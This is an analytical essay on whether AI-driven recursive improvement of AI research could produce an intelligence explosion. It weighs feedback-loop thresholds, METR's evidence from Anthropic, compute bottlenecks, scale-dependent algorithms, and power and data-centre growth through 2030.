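Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This increase, which sceptics often cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion, built up over more than forty years. At one doubling every two years, density doubled 21 or 22 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If chips had done the research, and had become twice as productive at it with each doubling, progress would have sped up enormously. Research can therefore become much harder without stopping an explosion, as long as AI's research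 ability grows faster than the difficulty.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how the two compare in AI research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. On this scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. They then multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

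- The return to research is about 1. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and the staff and computing power devoted to research also roughly triple.
- The effect of better algorithms on ability is about 6.5. Across past models, the index rises by 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant e), and the paper assumes that more efficient algorithms help equally. Doubling either one adds about 4.5 points.
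- The effect of ability on research is the percentage by which one more index point raises research productivity. Almost no direct evidence exists for this, so the paper calculates the value it would need to have.

If that value is x, the condition is

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.15

Gaining one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. If the return to research is 1, maintaining the pace then takes about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if a model that is one point better provides that increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

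The 9% estimate uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its baseline. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

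Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the effect per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points may therefore be too low for the newest models.

Self-reports are a weak basis for the calculation. In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail. Controlled trials can give very different results. In one from early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Starting the calculation from that slowdown would raise the 9% only to 10%. In its February update, METR (2026) wrote that AI now probably speeds developers up, but that its newer data are very weak evidence of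 how much, because lower pay had changed who took part and METR could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. An estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every part of building a model, puts the return to research at about 2 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. A much lower estimate for small models, 1.5-fold a year, raises the threshold above 40%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July that its internal coding agents' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress has not sped up to match, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

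AI may also improve some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising. They call this a growth spurt, and while it lasts it could look like the start of an explosion.

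### Why Naam's gap is wider

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September on Noah Smith's blog that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Comparing 9% with 15% implies a factor of less than two. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to different assumptions about how much AI had raised research productivity by the time of Claude Opus 4.8.

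| Total rise in research productivity | Rise per index point | How many times stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.7% | 9.4 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.0% | 5.2 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9.1% | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.0 |

The last row gives 17% instead of 15% because of compounding. Naam's range corresponds to a rise of between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold.

The survey figures give the same range once they are corrected for the computing power that research also needs. Engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own work, but researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate. If people become four times as productive and the other inputs stay the same, research as a whole becomes about 4^(1/3), or 1.6, times as productive. The loop would then have to be 5.3 times stronger. If people become only twice as productive, the top of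 the range in METR's survey of technical workers, it would have to be 10.7 times stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues mention that gains in research tend to be smaller than gains in people's work, but they do not correct the 9% for this. The correction is reasonable, so Naam's range seems to fit the evidence up to mid-2026 better, provided the return to research is about 1. If the return is 2, both factors halve.

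Naam also uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that from January to July, the models had an 80% success rate on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. In METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on three-hour tasks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting index scores suggests about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as Naam's estimate for OpenAI's research tasks.

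Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different, but the gap is still good evidence that AI can do less real research alone than its success on tidy tests suggests. July's results were no better than the average for the period, but the share of longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own at least doubled between March and October.

These figures measure how close AI is to working alone, not how much it speeds up its own improvement. An assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher a lot of time. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Naam notes that in Anthropic's figures AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

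In autumn 2026, Garicano and Imas fitted a spending-based economic model of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

The finding that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before is weak evidence by itself against an intelligence explosion, because an index like Epoch AI's would show this rise in any case. If algorithms stopped improving, each extra point on the index would still take about 17% more training compute than the last. An argument against an explosion has to show that the resources needed for each point grow faster than the research ability it adds. Garicano and Imas's model addresses that comparison, but its estimate of AI's contribution to research relies on the same limited data as the other estimates.

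### METR's evidence from Anthropic

METR's November report is the main evidence for a stronger feedback loop. Anthropic gave METR figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR's team still disagrees about how to interpret the evidence. Most members think Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

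METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

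If a model less than 4.5 index points better doubled productivity, that would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the poll figures would need the same correction for computing power as the earlier survey's.

METR's own estimates give a more useful check. Suppose that software accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general, and that the contribution of hardware has not changed. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast:

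0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, software progress without AI would be about 1.4 times as fast as before, so AI has roughly doubled its pace. In the table, a twofold rise means the loop must become 3.6 times stronger. The true factor could be higher, since Anthropic's newest models are more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could also be lower, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the pace takes more than twice the effort. METR's findings are therefore compatible with a loop that is much stronger than a year ago but still too weak to sustain itself.

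Most of METR's case depends on private data. Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models, but not the three it trained between July and October and has kept internal. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9-fold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

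The 80% guess is even harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

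*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports another objection, that Anthropic's growth in ability seems to come from even faster growth in its spending on compute. METR rules out only faster growth in training compute, so compute used for experiments or to run research agents could still explain part of the acceleration.

### The comparison with mathematics

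The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen abruptly. He bases this on mathematics, where AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Patel thinks AI research is similar to mathematics because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both let AI practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. He argues that in every field with checkable answers, AI has gone from below average to better than the best people within a few years.

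Patel adds that today's AI works at about ten times human speed. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, since it can also work nights and weekends.

The mathematics problems AI solves have become far harder since 2023 and its progress has not slowed, so harder problems need not slow AI down. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas testing whether a new training method works in a leading model may take weeks and thousands of chips. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for the result. Naam expects superhuman AI in formal mathematics but doubts that it will bring equally good judgment in other fields.

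Patel's comparison works best for the parts of AI research where small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the field fits that description. AI's research judgment is improving, at least on the choices Anthropic has tested. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

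### A steady public index

If the loop were already strong across the industry, the best public models should be improving at an increasing rate, but Epoch AI's index does not show this. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate, with data up to December 2025, was about 15 points a year.

The index's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI links that change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It warns that models may not have improved as much at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Progress can therefore speed up because of a new kind of model, even if AI does little of the research.

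Since then, AI has helped researchers more and companies have spent far more on research. Yet the public pace has hardly changed, as one would expect if research were getting harder about as fast as the effort behind it was growing. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop up to the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about the months since, because the index covers few unreleased models. METR also accepts that Anthropic's pace could double without changing the frontier if its earlier progress was unusually slow.

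In September, Anthropic itself reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its early-November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

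Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. One doubling does not show that it will compound. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback with a ratio similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

R = g/σ

Here g is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, and σ is how much harder that improvement makes further progress. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effect fades. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips and researchers speed up progress without changing R, so progress can be rapid even when feedback is weak.

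Conversely, feedback above the threshold may be hard to see at first, because an improvement helps only after developers build it into the next model. If R is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, an improvement's extra effect takes at least ten months to double, however much research the company does. A self-sustaining loop could therefore be under way even if the index stays steady for a few months.

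Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each of two equal companies gets a feedback of 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration from its own improvements alone, but the two sources add up to 1.1, which is enough. An estimate for Anthropic alone could therefore miss an acceleration in the industry.

### The measurement that would decide it

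We still don't know how much more research a company gets done when its model improves by one index point while its staff and compute stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure this. A company could randomly assign comparable research teams to its newest model or the previous one, give them equal computing power, and compare how much each team improves the company's training algorithms. Nobody would have to work without AI, and measuring each team's results would avoid the problem METR had with timing people who run several agents at once.

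The company would have to repeat the trial with several generations of models, since the effect per point is probably changing. It would also have to publish how fast its algorithms are improving and how fast each research input is growing, because these figures determine the threshold. If the extra research per point stayed above the threshold, AI would be getting better at research faster than research was getting harder. If it stayed well below, even a doubled pace would depend on continued growth in staff and compute.

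AI companies already hold much of the necessary data. McCandlish says Anthropic will publish an analysis of its own pace within weeks. Another overall speed-up figure would not settle the question unless the company also published what it spent on staff, experiments and running AI agents.

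## Whether research can speed up without more computing power

The software loop works only if AI can keep improving its algorithms on existing chips. But AI research is largely experimental, and researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. If a company's chips can complete 1,000 test runs a week, a thousand researchers can each have one run a week, but a million automated researchers could each have one only about every 19 years. Running the automated researchers would also take up some of the chips.

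Experiments already take up most of the chips that companies use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

Tom Davidson considers compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In his account, a sceptic can accept that a huge automated workforce would get more out of each experiment, but still argue that once experiments are as good as they can be, their number limits progress. The sceptic would add that each new idea takes more experiments than the last, so progress would slow on fixed hardware.

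### The ceiling on the speed-up

By the constant-elasticity formula, if research labour becomes unlimited while the compute for experiments stays fixed, research can become at most

(1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ))

times as fast, where w is the weight on compute and the elasticity σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti's multiplier for weak links has the same form. The table gives both inputs equal weight, so w is one half. The middle column uses the 900-fold increase in labour from Davidson and Houlden's scenario.

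| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up from twice the labour | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.37 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 10/11 | 1.41 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | none |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | about 300 | none |

When the elasticity is close to 1, a small error in it changes the ceiling greatly. Raising the elasticity from 1/2 to 2/3 doubles the ceiling, but raising it from 5/6 to 10/11, a change of less than 0.08, multiplies the ceiling by 32. An estimate slightly below 1 is therefore almost useless for deciding how far an explosion could go. It is more useful for estimating how fast one would start. With 900 times the labour, elasticities from 1/2 to 1 give speed-ups of 2 to 30, close to the range of 2 to 32 that Davidson and Houlden assumed.

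Equal weights may overstate labour's share. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute makes up about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. Giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling at an elasticity of 5/6 from 32 to about 8.

A ceiling rules out infinite growth but can still allow a takeoff. If software improved 32 times as fast, a year of progress at today's rate would take about eleven days.

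### Opposite results from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research itself. They also worked out what returns to research, r, an explosion on fixed hardware would require once AI can fully replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple software loop.
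- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. That is 2 with equal weights, and 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds.
- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity from how far the companies' mix of compute and staff shifted as relative prices changed:

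ln(research compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade, and the companies responded by using so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. This gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of calculations. A test on a small model that was informative in 2016 may be a poor guide to the far larger models of 2024. They therefore estimated how many full-size experiments a company could run by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. The cost of a full-size experiment rose, because models grew faster than calculations got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could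 not replace experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, computing power is therefore close to a hard limit on how much research can speed up. Otherwise, it may hardly be a limit.

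The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show how companies changed it when prices changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply a research-to-training ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research differently.

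The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. Both later co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson was answering researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, an elasticity of 0.7 would limit the speed-up to about fivefold. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research.

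Davidson's first objection is that estimates from ordinary industries may not apply. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. In the table, doubling labour has almost the same effect at every elasticity shown, so data from such settings would do little to show which elasticity is right. But the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Davidson adds that long-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around the input they have most of, and that fast-thinking AI might do this in days or weeks.

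Industrial estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. If they are right, the ceiling on the speed-up must be above six, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 is too low when the inputs have equal weight, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

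He replies that researchers could test ideas on ever smaller fractions of a company's chips and extrapolate the results. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-full-size experiments than before. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed, which is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. However, the experiments grew in absolute size, which could not continue on fixed hardware.

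Abundant labour could also improve the choice of experiments. Automated researchers could think longer about each idea, design better tests and stop unpromising runs early. The gains could be large, but they are limited. If nine out of ten experiments now yield no useful information, better choices could make the same chips at most ten times as productive.

More efficient algorithms could remove the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1. This works if experiments on models of fixed ability remain useful as the best models improve. If each experiment must instead use a fixed fraction of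 the compute used in the largest training runs, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments. Efficiency may also improve faster for running models than for training them, and the number of experiments would then grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

Davidson's last two arguments rely more on judgment. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by less than tenfold, but accepts that a sceptic could simply disagree. He also thinks there are several ways to improve AI, such as building better tools around existing models, and that an explosion needs only one that doesn't depend on large experiments. One would suffice, but only if it could improve AI enough to produce an explosion.

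He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 5/6 and 1. He puts the chance that software alone multiplies effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year at 10–40%. At the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues assume, that increase would take more than ten years. Research would therefore have to average more than ten times its usual pace, which is impossible if the elasticity is 0.7. If the elasticity is 5/6, that pace is possible only with an enormous workforce, and only if ideas do not get much harder to find.

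### Whether small experiments reveal good ideas

Some methods save the same proportion of compute in models of every size, while scale-dependent methods save a larger proportion in larger models. If the most valuable ideas are scale-dependent, researchers who run only small experiments might overlook them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without important inventions from 2012 to 2023. Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate effects. The main exception was the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In small models, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. This advantage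 grows to about 350 times when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, which the paper takes as the trend for notable models in 2023.

The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data, which improved efficiency 3.7-fold at that size. In the paper's current version, these two changes account for 88% of a 3,360-fold efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each word), contributed a factor of about 2.6. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, later studies suggest that mixture-of-experts models also save more compute at larger sizes.

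Anson Ho and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in how performance scales with size had contributed very little. But the largest published models tend to be the newest, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues could separate them by experiment, but their models had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so their figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. When they varied the key difference between the two designs by 25% either way, scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

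They found that a series of ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the algorithmic progress in the historical record may therefore come from larger machines rather than new inventions.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

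C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose ability, C, depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and training compute, T. If A starts at least a hundred times as large as T, a hundredfold increase in compute raises ability ten-thousandfold. The usual accounting would attribute half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to algorithms. Yet if compute stopped growing, better algorithms would add nothing. Real AI is unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows why estimates of r made while compute was growing may be too high for a software explosion. It also weakens Davidson's argument from history, because measured progress could stay steady while researchers found fewer new ideas.

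In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that researchers need compute to discover such ideas as well as to benefit from them. His team at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters. Together, the improvements that help at any size made training about 3.5 times as efficient, while earlier research found gains of 10 to 50 times or more from scale-dependent advances. He answers Davidson's point about small experiments by noting that leading companies' "small" tests now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects that used to require the largest machines.

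A company with a large fixed stock of chips could already benefit from many methods that work best at scale. Josephson's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He attributes its strong performance to better algorithms, the most important of which work best at scale. Automated researchers would have difficulty finding more such methods because only a few researchers could use a large share of the chips at once.

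Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments can often identify ideas that will work at larger scales. Even in tiny models, the transformer clearly performed better and gained a larger lead as size increased, so a researcher could have seen its promise without a large computer. But small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published an earlier version of the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. It gave too little weight to data, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small. Companies that followed it would have wasted more compute as their models grew.

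James Tillman and Davidson discuss the problem in Forethought's November podcast, which describes the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as breakthroughs that help only at large scale. The notes on scale-dependent algorithms, which Gundlach and colleagues credit to Tillman, explain why discovery is harder with a small compute budget. On today's machines, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so almost anyone would notice the advantage. With less compute, the advantage is smaller, and researchers need better judgment to recognise it.

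Tillman thinks scale-dependence could count for or against a software explosion. It suggests that past progress would have been slower on fixed hardware, but each increase in scale may also make new methods usable. An explosion that started on much larger machines than today's might therefore have more room for improvement. This partly offsets Eth and Davidson's argument that an explosion is more likely the sooner AI can automate its own research.

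The evidence on scale mostly concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Tillman expects that progress to depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward its successes. He says nobody has conclusively shown this dependence on scale.

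### How to measure the elasticity

AI companies could measure the elasticity by randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets, then comparing how much the teams improve the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but warn that it would be expensive. Replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents would make it cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

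Doubling labour while keeping compute fixed would show whether extra labour helps at all, but not the limit on how much it can help. If labour and compute have equal weights, twice the labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.40 when the elasticity of substitution between them is 5/6, and 1.41 when it is 1. No realistic trial could detect that difference. With a hundred times the labour, the factors would be 6 and 10. Companies can't hire that many more people for a trial, but they could run a hundred times as many AI agents. Some teams should also get more of both labour and compute, to show how much progress researchers lose by duplicating one another's work.

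The company would then have to try the teams' best methods in a full-size model. If methods that looked good in small runs kept their advantage, experiments would not have to grow with the largest models, and Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic approach would be the better guide. If many of them failed, the number of chips available for large tests would limit even a very large automated workforce. Ho and Whitfill point out that only a few organisations have enough compute to run the full-size test.

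## Whether power, chips, memory and money can keep growing

The dispute over experiments matters most if the stock of chips, which has grown very fast so far, stops growing. Since 2010, companies have increased the compute they use to train leading models four- to fivefold a year, and the larger machines have also allowed more experiments. Many sceptics expect a shortage of electricity, chips, memory or money to end this growth within a few years.

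### A baseline from 2024

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) is a good baseline because it quantifies each physical constraint. It concludes that a company could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run and in line with fourfold growth a year. The estimate assumes that someone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the run, but the paper leaves open whether anyone would.

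The table gives the estimated range for the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. The last column shows when runs would reach that range if they grew fourfold a year from about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest run in mid-2024.

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (operations) | When fourfold growth would get there |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2028–2030 |
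| Power at linked American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028–2032 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2030–2032 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2029–2035 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2032–2035 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, while training data was the most uncertain of the constraints.

The latency wall is a limit on training speed that extra chips can't remove. A model trains on its data in batches, and each batch has to pass forwards and then backwards through the model's layers, one layer at a time, before the model's weights are updated and the next batch can start. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit.

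One of Epoch AI's examples is a model with 700 trillion parameters. At the usual 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter, it would train on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or about 233 million batches of 60 million tokens each. To finish training in nine months, each batch could take only a tenth of a second, which is enough for about 850 layers if every layer takes at least 120 microseconds. A bigger model would need more layers and more batches, so it would not finish in time. But this run would take 6 × 10³¹ operations, 300 times the forecast for 2030, so latency is unlikely to matter this decade.

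### The trend since GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If training compute grew fourfold each year from there, it would reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations by mid-2025, close to the published estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. The leading models of 2026 have no established public estimate because their developers keep such figures secret, but the size of the developers' data centres offers an indirect check.

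Epoch AI measures the computing capacity of the largest AI data centres in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase a year. An earlier Epoch AI paper, which PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025) summarises, found 2.5-fold growth a year since 2019, so construction has sped up.

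Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. One H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If training used a fifth of that capacity, a million H100s would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. If training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would reach 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. A single site could therefore carry out a training run large enough to keep up with that trend, though this doesn't show that any company has done so.

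The sites due to open next suggest slower growth. The largest one planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s. Growth from 1.1 to 3.7 million in eighteen months is a doubling about every ten months instead of every seven. The slowdown may be smaller than this, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only once construction has started. Even at the slower pace, the largest site would match about 28 million H100s by mid-2030, which is more than the almost 20 million needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations.

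### Power

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was the largest operating AI data centre in November 2026, with a capacity of 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. Epoch AI expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. They cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20–40%. Together the three sites had nearly as much capacity as all North American AI data centres had at the end of 2023.

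Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecast in *Scaling Intelligence* that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. They expect training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, but the largest run's power demand to grow only 2.2- to 2.9-fold, because chips do more work per watt each year and longer runs spread the same work over more time. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

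The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, due in the second quarter of 2028. It will have 2,263 megawatts of computing hardware, or about 2.7 gigawatts with overheads. A site for a 4-gigawatt run would have to be about 50% larger. A 16-gigawatt run would need more power than the five largest planned sites combined.

A company could also link several sites. OpenAI will use Fairwater Wisconsin, which it shares with Microsoft, and a Stargate site in New Mexico. Together they would have about 4 gigawatts of computing hardware in 2028. Distance is not a serious obstacle, because the sites have to combine their results only once per batch. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop connecting the major American data centres, each exchange would take about 0.11 seconds. That allows 240 million batches in 300 days, more than the 700-trillion-parameter model would need.

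Arranging electricity for a data center takes longer than constructing the buildings. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The other lead times in the table come from Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and apply to the United States.

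| What has to be built or delivered | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| AI data centre | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Gas or solar power plant | under 2 years |
| Large transformer | up to 2 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | about 5 years |
| Power station above 3 gigawatts | about 5 years |
| Transmission line | about 10 years |

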